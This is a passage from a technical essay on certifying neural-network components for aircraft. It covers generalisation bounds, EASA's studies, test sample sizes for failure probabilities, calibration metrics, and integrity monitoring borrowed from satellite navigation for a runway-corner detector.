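Lotfi and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They guaranteed an error of at most about 58% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and about 93% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Random guessing would give errors of 90% and 99.9%, so the bounds are informative, but they are too loose for any safety assessment. They fell to about 17% and 41% when the team used part of the training data to choose the prior and computed the bound on the rest. Much of that improvement comes from holding back some examples, as with a test set.

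More recently, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) derived bounds for language models that tighten as the models grow, provided the training text grows in proportion. A team with a fixed set of runway images can't rely on this result, because its training data wouldn't grow with the model.

Valle-Pérez and Louis, in *Generalization bounds* (2020), set out seven requirements for methods of predicting generalisation error. The prediction should vary correctly with the complexity of the data, the size of the training set, the network's architecture and the training algorithm. It should also be reasonably close to the true error, efficient to compute and mathematically rigorous. Their own PAC-Bayes bound uses the functions a network represents instead of its parameters, and they found that it performed significantly better than parameter-based bounds.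 It met four of the requirements, but it did not cover differences between training algorithms, and the evidence on efficiency and rigour was promising but inconclusive. An aviation authority could hardly accept a guarantee whose rigour was still in doubt, though it could perhaps tolerate a slow computation.

### What EASA's own studies found

EASA first examined these questions with Daedalean in a ten-month project that ended in March 2020. Their study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), used a visual landing system as its example. Based on this study, EASA concedes that complexity-based bounds are often too loose for large networks, and the table above shows why. EASA does not rule out that applicants could rely on sharper bounds in the foreseeable future.

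In slides from November of that year, after the study, EASA (2020) still called a generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance.

MLEAP, the research project meant to refine the means of compliance, ran from May 2022 to May 2024. Its partners were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They tried methods first on simple public data sets and then on aviation tasks, which were much more varied. According to slides from EASA (2024), the public sets included 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of clothing, 50,000 heartbeat recordings and 1,000 training samples for detecting craters.

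| Aviation task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control speech | Transcribes spoken instructions despite noise and different accents | Word error rate of 10% |
| Visual inspection | Finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy |
| ACAS Xu | Reproduces the lookup tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones | A complete fit to the tables |

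Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, that they tried several generalisation bounds on small models and data sets. The bounds behaved differently across architectures, so conclusions from one method did not carry over easily. The aviation tasks showed the same pattern. The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks, which gave the team some confidence that the performance measured on the test set would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks.

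The first of these results is more favourable than the CoDANN finding, but it depends on the size of the network and the supply of data. On 60,000 images, EASA's VC formula gives a gap of 0.28 even for d = 1,000, so a precise bound for an image network of any size would need a sharper method. Of the three tasks, ACAS Xu is the least like interpreting images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. It also comes closest to meeting the requirements of a learning-theory bound, because its lookup tables supply the right answer for every entry and its inputs have few dimensions.

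The project's recommendations give bounds a supporting role. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) sets out a development process in which the team evaluates the bounds before training, along with the quality and volume of the data, and makes a hypothesis about the performance the model must reach. After training, the team checks the bounds and tests the hypothesis with technical metrics and application-specific indicators. If the model falls short, the team can go back to the data. Evaluating a bound before training can at least show that a proposed network is too large for the available data to support a guarantee.

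Galibert and colleagues also want applicants to provide other evidence, including statistical hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios, conformal prediction (a method that produces prediction sets with guaranteed coverage) and error analysis. One reason is that every bound depends on assumptions about the data. Another is that the developers of a model with 95% accuracy still have to examine how the 5% of wrong predictions are distributed.

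### Whether a loose bound can still rank models

Defenders of these bounds argue that a bound far too large for every network can still help developers choose among networks, provided it is larger for those that generalise worse. Developers could then keep their validation images for other purposes, and EASA's objective LM-07 already asks them to weigh complexity when they select a model family.

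Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested this on a large scale in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image networks, varying settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and measured the generalisation gap for each. They compared the ranking of the networks by gap with the rankings predicted by more than 40 complexity measures. The VC dimension and the number of parameters tended to rank the networks in the wrong order, because larger networks often had smaller gaps. Several measures based on the size of the weights also tended to get the order wrong. Measures related to PAC-Bayes, which reflect how far the parameters can move before performance suffers, were among the best predictors.

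This damages the case for the classical bounds, whose penalty on complexity was supposed to be one of their merits. A team that followed that penalty here would often have chosen the network with the larger generalisation gap. Galibert and colleagues describe the same problem when they list misunderstanding generalisation bounds among the common mistakes in industrial practice. They note that some norm-based measures, which use the size of the weights, correlate negatively with generalisation.

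*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) argues that a good average correlation can hide failures, and tests whether each measure predicts generalisation correctly under every change of settings. None of the measures examined did so reliably. A measure that ranks networks well when the developers change the width may fail when they change the amount of training data.

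A team could still use a PAC-Bayes measure to reduce fifty candidate networks to five, since it would then evaluate those five directly and a poor ranking would only mean missing a better candidate. But the safety assessment needs a margin in percentage points, which a ranking can't provide. For large networks, EASA's current alternative is to compute the bound from test results, which requires the applicant to find enough independent test images.

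## The case for test samples sized to the safety target

A learning-theory bound is loose because it has to hold for every model that training could have produced. Test images play no part in training, so a bound computed from test results has to hold only for the finished model and does not depend on the size of the network.

Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, give the theoretical reason, which is that a trained model's error does not depend on the other models the team might have trained. Low complexity is therefore sufficient for a small generalisation gap but not necessary. They prove that a linear model with more parameters than training examples can memorise any set of labels and still have almost no test error, even when its parameters are far from the true ones. An authority that rejected a network for its size could therefore be rejecting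 one that generalises well.

Testing also works for any kind of model, including one whose supplier keeps the design secret. Durand and colleagues compare it to hardware qualification. In their view, a certification team can verify performance with only the finished model and the certification data, and training records are good practice but may be less critical. EASA would require more, since many of its objectives concern training. But testing gives safety engineers an upper limit on an error rate, with a stated confidence, that they can use directly.

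### How many samples a test needs

For a single fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size for a gap of at most ε:

**N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)**

A gap of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 18,450 independent samples, whereas EASA's complexity formula required 1.2 × 10¹¹ for a network with a VC dimension of one million. The smaller figure uses log(2/δ), where the 2 covers deviations in both directions. If the applicant only has to show that the error is not too high, log(1/δ) is enough and the number falls to about 14,980. Halving the gap, ε, quadruples the number of samples in both cases.

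Hoeffding's inequality applies to any score between 0 and 1, but it allows for the widest possible spread of results. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the exact binomial limit is tighter. If the model makes k errors on N samples, its upper limit is the value of p that solves:

**Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ**

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With δ = 0.05, a model whose true error rate was above this limit would make k or fewer errors in fewer than 5% of such tests. This is what 95% confidence means here, and it does not mean that the model has a 95% probability of being safe.

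The formula used to calculate the upper limit on the miss rate can decide whether a component passes. Suppose the sign detector misses 400 of 10,000 independent sign images, or 4%. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 5.2%. At that rate, if misses are independent, the system would lose a sign under the earlier eight-of-twelve rule with probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The exact binomial limit for the same images is 4.3%, which lowers the probability of losing a sign to 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the allowance.

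For low error rates the simplest plan is a test with no failures at all. With k = 0 the binomial formula reduces to (1 − p)ᴺ = δ, so:

**N ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)**

| Error rate to show, at 95% confidence | Samples with no failure | Samples with one failure | Samples under Hoeffding, with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | about 470 | about 15,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 1.5 million |
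| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 150 million |

The last row corresponds to Durand and colleagues' requirement for the runway detector, 10⁻⁴ per approach. Their company, Xwing, had a cargo airline that operated more than 400 flights a week. At one approach per flight, the airline would need about 75 weeks to collect 29,956 approaches. That is slow but possible, unlike a test for a target near 10⁻⁹.

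A zero-failure test can reject a model that meets the target. A detector with a true error rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times better than a target of 10⁻³, would still fail the 2,995-sample test about one time in four. The applicant can choose a longer test that allows one or two failures, but has to do so before testing begins. A team that sees a failure at sample 2,000 and only then extends the test to 4,740 samples has given itself two chances to pass, so its real confidence is below 95%.

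Developers often have several finished candidates and want to use one held-out set both to choose among them and to bound the winner's error. For bounds that don't depend on complexity, EASA's *Concept Paper* refers applicants to Kawaguchi and colleagues, who base theirs on a validation set. A bound of this kind follows from Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of the variance of the loss, γ²:

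**E_out ≤ E_val + √[2γ² · log(M/δ) / N] + 2·log(M/δ) / (3N)**

E_val is the error on the held-out set, and M is the number of candidates. The candidates can depend on the training data in any way, but not on the held-out data. With 10,000 images, a thousand candidates and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.3 percentage points at the maximum variance of 0.25. If the team can justify assuming that every candidate errs less than 5% of the time, the margin falls to 1.0 point. The formula resembles the learning-theory bound for M models, but here M counts only the models tested on the held-out set, not the vast number that training could have produced.

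### From the safety objective to a miss rate

The applicant still has to know what error rate to demonstrate. Pai derives one for the sign detector, which is part of an aircraft emergency braking system. The system can alert the crew and brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai considers only the alert.

The allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missed signs comes from the earlier case study that Pai builds on. Starting from the objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, that study allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. It then halved this figure, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and encounters two "No Entry" signs. Pai states the result per flight or taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs makes it a probability per sign.

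The aircraft's stopping distance limits the system to twelve images of each sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes decelerate the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared. Reaction and braking use about 66 of the 85 metres from which the system must detect a sign, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for the twelve images. Pai calls the twelve results a *detection vector*.

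Only the number of hits in the vector matters, not their order. If confirmation takes x hits, then y = 12 − x + 1 misses are enough to lose the sign. When each image has the same miss probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of losing the sign is:

**P(sign lost) = Σᵢ₌ᵧ¹² C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ**

Two of Pai's printed equations have a misprint in the exponent, but the results agree with this formula. Pai plots the probability of losing the sign for different thresholds and finds workable combinations with thresholds of five to seven hits and miss probabilities p between about 0.087 and 0.177. Pai chooses a threshold of six hits, so seven misses are enough to lose the sign. With that threshold, the probability reaches the allowance when p is about 0.124. Pai requires p to be at most 0.1. At p = 0.1, the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance.

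| Quantity | Pai's value |
|---|---|
| Objective for the failure condition | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| Allowance for missed signs | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |
| Images in the detection vector | 12 |
| Confirmation threshold | 6 hits |
| Highest tolerable miss probability per image | 0.124 |
| Required miss probability per image | 0.1 or less |
| Required recall in the test | 0.9 or more |
| Tolerable miss ratio | 0.187 |
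| Independent samples | 26,393 |

The earlier case study used a Poisson distribution to set a threshold of five hits and a miss probability of up to 0.19. With the binomial formula, those values give a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the allowance.

The *tolerable miss ratio* is the allowable share of misses in a detection vector. Pai computes it as the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve: (1.2 + 1.04)/12 ≈ 0.187. This seems unworkable as a limit on every vector, because it allows only two misses while the confirmation rule tolerates six, and a detector that exactly meets the 0.1 requirement would exceed the limit in about one vector in nine. The ratio may be more useful as a warning sign than as a requirement.

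To calculate the sample size, Pai sets the tolerance ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and sets δ to 10⁻³ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 26,393 samples. Pai notes that this figure is pessimistic and that other methods could give a lower one. With the exact binomial limit, a 10% miss rate on about 6,500 sign images would put the upper limit at 0.112 with 99.9% confidence.

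The derivation assumes that the camera works normally, the data arrive intact and in order, pre-processing does no harm, and nothing in the scene resembles a "No Entry" sign. Pai considers only cases in which a sign is present, which leaves out false alerts, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. A low confirmation threshold protects against missed signs but makes false confirmations more likely, so including false alerts could change the choice of six.

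The binomial formula also assumes that misses are independent, but Pai accepts that images from one video are not. The defence is that the formula only sets the requirements, and the team must still verify the component on real image sequences. This defence holds if the team tests the complete component against the 2 × 10⁻⁴ allowance as well as the network against the 0.1 limit. Each encounter with a sign then counts as one trial, so the images within it need not be independent. To show at 95% confidence that the component meets the allowance, the team would need 14,978 encounters without a lost sign. At two signs per flight, a fleet the size of Xwing's would reach that number in about 19 weeks, though it would pass many signs more than once.

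### Which metrics give a failure probability

In Pai's example, the test metric is *recall*, the share of sign images in which the detector finds the sign. Subtracting recall from 1 gives the miss rate, which estimates the probability the safety assessment needs. Most other metrics that machine-learning teams report are harder to convert into that probability.

| Metric | What it measures | Use in a safety assessment |
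|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of sign images with a detection | 1 − recall estimates the miss probability |
| False positive rate | Share of sign-free images with a detection | Estimates the probability of a false detection |
| Precision | Share of detections that are correct | Usable only if the frequency of signs in operation is known |
| Mean average precision | Precision averaged over many settings of the detector and the scoring | No direct conversion |
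| Mean absolute or squared error | Average size of the error | Gives only a crude limit on large errors |

Precision depends on the share of test images that show a sign. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 99% if half the test images show a sign. Its precision falls to 48% if one image in a hundred shows a sign, as might happen on a real taxi run. Overall accuracy has the same weakness, because the mix of test images also determines how much each kind of error counts.

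Another problem with mean average precision is that most of what it averages is irrelevant to an aircraft's safety assessment. An object detector attaches a confidence score to each detection, and the system ignores detections that score below some threshold. To compute average precision, developers vary this threshold and average the precision over the resulting levels of recall. They often repeat the calculation for several definitions of a correct detection, from a predicted box that roughly overlaps the true one to a box that matches it closely, and average the results. But an aircraft will operate with one threshold, and its safety assessment will have one definition of failure.

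Durand and colleagues report average precisions of 0.89 for the box around the runway and 0.99 for its corners. Despite these high scores, their simulation gave an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the requirement. The estimate is rough because they deliberately stopped the simulation early to illustrate what an applicant might do after a poor result, such as switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway. The scores also came from validation images, while the estimate came from simulated approaches, but the failure probability still could not have been calculated from the scores alone.

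A mean error does not show how the errors are distributed. If a model estimates the distance to a sign with a mean absolute error of one metre, the share of estimates that are wrong by more than ten metres could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Markov's inequality rules out a higher share, but a limit of 10% is useless for most safety objectives. Testers can instead decide what error would be dangerous and count how often it occurs. Each test case is then a success or a failure, so the binomial formulas apply and give the kind of probability that EASA asks for under SA-01.

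### How reuse spoils a test set

These sample sizes are valid only if the test images had no influence on the model. Suppose a team builds twenty sign detectors, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests them on the same 1,000 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best detector will miss about 3.7% in the test by luck, and the team will choose it. On new images it would miss 5% again. The test can understate the miss rate even more if developers look at the images the detector missed and add similar ones to the training data, because later versions then improve more on those cases than on others.

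EASA warns that further iteration after the final test may require a new test set, but does not specify how much iteration would make one necessary. It also requires that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets. Read literally, this requirement could still be met if neighbouring video frames were placed in the training and test sets, so Durand and colleagues use a stricter rule and keep all images from one landing sequence on the same side of the split.

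Their certification team, alone or with engineers authorised to act for the FAA, sets aside part of every collection campaign as test data and hides it from the developers. Developers submit a model and receive only the evaluation results. If the model fails, the team may describe the general conditions in which it does badly but does not release the images. Each campaign adds new data to the test set, but theirs was still small, with 3,488 images from only nine flights, which amount to far fewer than 3,488 independent trials.

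Even if the developers never see the images, each result gives them some information about the test set, so it cannot safely be reused indefinitely. The amount of information depends on what the certification team reports. If the team allows twenty attempts and answers only "pass" or "fail", then until a model passes, the developers learn only that the earlier ones failed, so at most twenty models can ever reach the test. Dividing δ by twenty covers them all, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 33,400 samples for a gap of 0.01 instead of 18,450. For the zero-failure test with a target of 10⁻³, allowing five attempts raises the required number of samples from 2,995 to 4,603.

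Now suppose the certification team reports the measured error rate, which can take a hundred different values. The developers could respond differently to each value, so the number of models that might reach the twentieth attempt is enormous. A guarantee that covers all of them requires about 456,000 samples. Real developers would not exploit the test set so thoroughly, so this worst case probably overstates the damage from reusing it. Still, the certification team can avoid most of that damage simply by reporting less.

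Using a new test set for every attempt removes the influence of earlier results, but an applicant can still pass by trying enough times. A model that only just violates the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each fresh test at 95% confidence. Over fourteen such tests, the chance of at least one pass is about 51%. The authority would therefore have to limit the number of attempts or demand more confidence on each, even when all the data are new. The easiest remedy is to do the repeated tuning on validation data and use the test set once.

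### A validation pipeline for aircraft stress

A team from Airbus and Spanish research institutes has developed a fuller testing procedure. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a neural network that predicts how close parts of a fuselage are to structural failure. The network is meant to replace slower conventional calculations. It takes 26 inputs, including loads, the manoeuvre and the position on the fuselage, and predicts a *reserve factor* for each of six kinds of failure. A reserve factor of 0 means an extreme risk of failure, and 5 means a very low risk.

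| Step | What the team does | Result or method in the stress example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | Collects and prepares inputs and true answers | 26 inputs, six outputs |
| 2. Split | Checks that training and test data are similar but not duplicates | More than 95% of test points pass |
| 3. Model | Chooses and trains the network | Deep neural network |
| 4. Overall error | Computes average errors and the fit between predictions and true values | R² = 0.999 for one kind of failure |
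| 5. Error distribution | Examines the full range of errors | Rare but extreme errors |
| 6. Errors by input | Looks for inputs with unusual errors | Wider errors at a few positions |
| 7. Errors by output | Compares errors across predicted values | Wider errors at high reserve factors |
| 8. Explainability | Shuffles one input at a time to see how much the error rises | Three inputs matter most |
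| 9. Improvement | Uses the results to revise the data or model | More weight on errors at low reserve factors |
| 10. Uncertainty | Attaches an interval to each prediction | Intervals contain about 95% of true values |

In step 2, the team sorts the data into about 800 cells by position and other categories. A chi-squared test checks whether training and test data are spread over the cells in the same way. The team then measures the distance from each test point to the nearest training point in its cell. If the distance is unusually large, the network had little training data near that point. If it is unusually small, the point is nearly a copy of a training example and makes the test too easy. This check addresses the duplicate-frame problem more directly than a rule against shared data points. But it doesn't compare the test data with data from operation, so the training and test sets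 could both omit the same conditions.

The results of steps 4 and 5 show why an average can mislead. R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the predictions account for, and 0.999 on about a million test points is close to perfect. Most errors were tiny, but some were very large, and in some of those cases the network dangerously underestimated the risk of failure. Gaussian and Laplace distributions fitted to the errors both predicted too few very large ones, so an engineer who assumed Gaussian errors would have underestimated the chance of a dangerous one. A Cauchy distribution predicted far too many. Only a four-parameter distribution called Johnson's SU passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a fitted distribution with the data.

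Steps 6 and 7 locate the errors. Lacasa and colleagues used analysis of variance to compare average errors between groups, and Levene's test to compare their spread. Both differed significantly between *stringers*, the stiffeners that run along the fuselage, and errors varied much more on a few stringers than on the rest. For one of the loads, they found no significant linear trend (p = 0.59), but average error differed significantly between load ranges (p = 0.01). Errors also varied more at high reserve factors, where accuracy matters less.

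The team can use these findings in step 9 to add data or change how training penalises errors. This makes engineering sense, but the findings come from the test set, so the improved network needs a new test set. Generating one takes only computing time if the network imitates an existing calculation.

Lacasa and colleagues' procedure complements Pai's because it does not start from a safety objective or derive a failure probability. A developer could combine the two by defining a dangerous overestimate of the reserve factor and counting how often it occurs. If none occurred in a million independent test points, its probability would be below 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, for the mix of loads in the test. The pipeline has since appeared in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*, and *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025),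 which addresses a related structural problem, cites it.

In step 10, the team builds one interval from the overall distribution of errors and others from the errors at particular inputs or outputs, then checks on separate data that each contains the true value about 95% of the time. It proposes combining them by keeping only the range they all share, which it calls the most conservative choice. But the shared range can't be wider than any of the individual intervals, so it will contain the true value less often. A cautious developer would use the range that covers all of them.

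## The case for calibrated error estimates checked in flight

A test before entry into service gives one error rate across all inputs, so it can't show whether the current output is wrong. If the component also estimates the error in each output, the system can discard a doubtful one before anyone acts on it.

Aircraft that use satellite navigation already check error estimates in flight. The receiver computes a limit on its current position error, and the aircraft stops relying on the computed position when that limit grows too large for the operation. Aviation authorities have accepted this principle for decades, so a developer who could apply it to a neural network would not need a new concept of safety.

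Rejecting bad outputs can also lower the failure probability considerably. If a model produces a dangerous output in 1% of cases and a monitor misses one in a thousand of those, a dangerous output gets through once in 100,000 cases. To show the monitor's miss rate at 95% confidence through ordinary testing, the monitor must catch all of 2,995 dangerous outputs, and the team would have to process about 299,500 images to collect that many. A direct test of the 10⁻⁵ rate would take about as many images, so the team saves effort only if it can create faults artificially, and those faults must resemble real ones.

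An error estimate is useful even when the system keeps the output. Aircraft often combine measurements over time with a Kalman filter, which weights each measurement according to its variance. Engineers often set one fixed variance for a sensor, but Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, computed a new variance for each camera image. On one runway approach, the filter made the position estimates about twice as sharp without worsening their calibration.

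### How a network estimates its own error

A network that sorts images into classes usually ends with the softmax function, which turns its raw scores v into positive numbers that add up to 1:

**pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)**

Developers often treat the highest of these numbers as the model's confidence, but Cima and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to be calibrated. Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks were well calibrated, but by 2017 others had found that larger networks trained with newer methods were not.

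A network that estimates a quantity, such as the distance to a sign, can have an additional output for the standard deviation σ of its error. Developers can train both outputs with the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) of a Gaussian distribution. For a prediction μ and a true value y, it is:

**NLL = ½·log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)**

A larger σ reduces the second term but increases the first. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error for similar inputs. σ therefore captures aleatory uncertainty, such as the blur of a distant sign. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also captures the network's systematic errors on familiar inputs. For an unfamiliar input, the network has no errors to learn from, so σ may be far too small.

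Epistemic uncertainty requires a different method. In an *ensemble*, developers train several networks on the same task, for example from different random starting values, and compare their answers. *Dropout sampling* imitates this with one network by running the same image many times, each time with a random part of the network switched off. For M networks, the total variance is:

**σ²_total = (1/M)·Σ σₘ² + (1/M)·Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²**

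The first term is the average variance that the networks predict, and the second measures how much their estimates differ. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a clearly visible sign as 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41 metres, each with σ = 1 metre. The total variance is 1.4. For a snow-covered sign, they estimate 20, 35, 35, 50 and 60 metres, again with σ = 1 metre. The mean is still 40 metres, but the total variance is 191, a standard deviation of almost 14 metres.

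| Method | Uncertainty it mainly captures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | Aleatory | Often overconfident in large networks |
| Predicted variance | Aleatory, plus systematic errors on familiar inputs | Unreliable on unfamiliar inputs |
| Quantile regression, which trains outputs to match chosen quantiles | Aleatory | Theory assumes perfect training |
| Ensemble | Epistemic through disagreement | Several networks must run; all may make the same mistake |
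| Dropout sampling | Epistemic through disagreement | Many runs per image |
| Small random changes to the input | Sensitivity to noise | A stable wrong answer looks certain |

Computing time matters on an aircraft. Klushyn and colleagues added outputs to existing networks, which increased the number of operations by 4 to 16%, whereas an ensemble of five networks needs roughly five times as many operations as a single network.

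### How to score the estimates

For yes-or-no correctness, let pᵢ be the confidence attached to answer i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bins with similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

**ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share right in b − average confidence in b|**

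The *Brier score* and the negative log-likelihood use each answer separately:

**Brier = (1/N)·Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²**

**NLL = −(1/N)·Σ [cᵢ·log pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)·log(1 − pᵢ)]**

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. An *error–rejection curve* is closer to operational use. Testers discard a chosen share of the least confident answers and calculate the error rate of the rest. The three hypothetical sign detectors from the beginning score as follows.

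| Detector | Signs missed | ECE | Brier score | NLL | Missed after rejecting the least confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 99.9% confidence on every image | 2% | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.139 | 2% |
| B: 70% on every image | 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 30% |
| C: 99% on most, 59% on the rest | 5% | 0 | 0.033 | 0.118 | 1% |

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. A makes the fewest errors and has the best Brier score, but C has the best log-likelihood, even though both metrics are proper scoring rules. A miss at 99.9% confidence adds at most 1 to the Brier sum but 6.9 to the log-likelihood sum, so A's confident misses count much more in the log-likelihood. An applicant could therefore decide whether A or C wins by choosing the metric after the test.

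For numerical outputs, calibration means that intervals contain the true value as often as their stated level implies. If Ĉ(α) is the observed coverage of intervals with level α, the *average coverage error* over a set of K levels is:

**ACE = (1/K)·Σ_α |Ĉ(α) − α|**

A model can achieve the right coverage overall by giving every input the same wide interval. The *expected normalised calibration error* (ENCE) checks whether larger stated errors go with larger real ones. Testers sort the predictions by stated variance into B bins and compare the actual root-mean-square error with the stated one in each:

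**ENCE = (1/B)·Σ_b |actual error in b − stated error in b| / stated error in b**

Sharpness needs no true values, because it is simply the average standard deviation or interval width. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) combines sharpness and calibration. It compares the predicted cumulative distribution F with a step at the true value y:

**CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz**

The CRPS has the same unit as the prediction, and for a prediction without any spread it equals the absolute error. This makes it easy to interpret, but it penalises overconfidence only weakly. If a distance estimate is wrong by 10 metres, the CRPS is 9.4 metres with a Gaussian σ of 1 metre and 8.3 metres with a more realistic σ of 3 metres. The corresponding negative log-likelihoods are 50.9 and 7.6. For a component whose stated uncertainty has to trigger a warning, the log-likelihood reflects the danger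 better.

### What a good score can hide

Suppose a detector is right on 98% of images and always reports a confidence of 0.98. It is perfectly calibrated but never warns that a particular answer is more likely to be wrong. Using its confidence to reject a tenth of its answers would mean discarding them at random, so the rest would still be wrong 2% of the time. This detector would meet a requirement for calibration alone, but safety assessors could not credit it with self-monitoring.

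Calibration checks can also miss heavy tails in the error distribution. Suppose a system sets an error limit at 5.33 standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian, they exceed the limit about once in 10⁷ cases. If they follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, they exceed it about once in 1,000. A check of the 95% interval would hardly reveal the difference, because about 95% of errors lie within two standard deviations under both distributions. Checking more intervals helps, since 75% of the Student-t errors lie within one standard deviation, compared with 68% of the Gaussian ones. But to verify the 10⁻⁷ figure directly at 95% confidence, a team would need about 30 million independent cases with no errors beyond the limit.

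Klushyn and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, found heavy-tailed errors in real networks. They worked with YOLO-Pose models, fast networks that locate *keypoints* such as a person's knee or the corner of a runway. They left the trained networks unchanged and added outputs that predict a two-dimensional error distribution around each keypoint. They then used separate data to rescale these distributions, which were either Gaussian or Student-t. The table shows the results for one large network on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs.

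| Version | ACE | ENCE | NLL | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 0.025 | 0.154 | 5.47 | 0.948 |
| Gaussian | 0.060 | 0.081 | 5.42 | 0.948 |
| Student-t | 0.002 | 0.077 | 5.27 | 0.948 |

Gaussian rescaling almost halved one calibration error but more than doubled the other. It corrected the average size of the stated errors but not the shape of their distribution. Klushyn and colleagues attribute the heavy tails partly to the usual training loss, which gives very large errors almost no influence, so training does little to correct them.

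The ranking score measures how well the stated uncertainties separate accurate keypoints from inaccurate ones. Random ranking would score 0.831. Rescaling left the score unchanged because it makes the uncertainties larger or smaller without changing their order. A network that is confident about images it gets wrong therefore needs better training or a separate check.

### How satellite navigation limits an undetected error

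In navigation engineering, *integrity* means the trust users can place in a position, including the system's ability to warn them in time. The table gives the main terms and the values the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets in Annex 10 for satellite-guided Category I approaches, in which the pilot can descend to about 60 metres without seeing the runway.

| Term | Meaning | Category I value |
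|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | Largest tolerable position error | 40 m horizontally, 10–35 m vertically |
| Integrity risk | Probability of an error beyond the alert limit without a timely warning | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Time to alert | Longest tolerable delay before the warning | 6 seconds |
| Protection level | Limit on the current error, computed for the permitted integrity risk | Must stay below the alert limit |

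The protection level changes with the available satellites and their geometry. When it exceeds the alert limit, the system becomes unavailable and the crew uses other instruments. This can happen even when the true error is small, so an overly cautious protection level reduces availability without making the position more accurate.

A protection level has to cover faults that nobody has noticed. Receivers look for faults with *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (RAIM), which compares redundant measurements. Suppose three altimeters, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, read 100, 101 and 130 metres. Their mean is 110.3 metres, and the squared differences from it total 581. Three measurements of one unknown leave two independent checks, or *degrees of freedom*. If all three altimeters were working normally, this total would follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of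 freedom and exceed 23 only once in 100,000 cases. A monitor with that threshold would reject these readings. It would miss a fault that made all three altimeters read 30 metres too high, because their readings would still agree.

For a position, the same test uses the residual vector:

**r = z − H·x̂**

Here z contains the measurements, each divided by its standard deviation, x̂ is the best-fitting position, and H describes how the measurements change with position. If there is no fault, the squared length of r follows a chi-squared distribution with n − m degrees of freedom, where n is the number of measurements and m the number of unknowns. The test doesn't require the true position, so it can run in flight. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed faults. *Hazardous misleading information* occurs when the position error exceeds the alert limit but the residual stays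 below the threshold.

### A runway detector with a residual test

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted this test to a network that finds the four corners of a runway in an image. The aircraft's position and orientation, together called its *pose*, can be calculated from the corners' locations in the image and their known coordinates on the ground.

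Their network begins with a standard image model, which reduces the picture to a coarse grid of features. A small layer turns the grid into one map per corner. For each map, *soft argmax* averages all grid positions, weighted by a softmax of the map's values. The average can fall between grid cells, so the coarse grid doesn't limit the precision. Another small layer predicts a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation for each corner.

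The team trained on 10,093 images from LARD, a public set of runway images, and validated on 1,261. They cropped each image around the runway's known position, which assumes that another component has already found the runway. They also split the images at random, which may have put pictures of the same runway in both sets.

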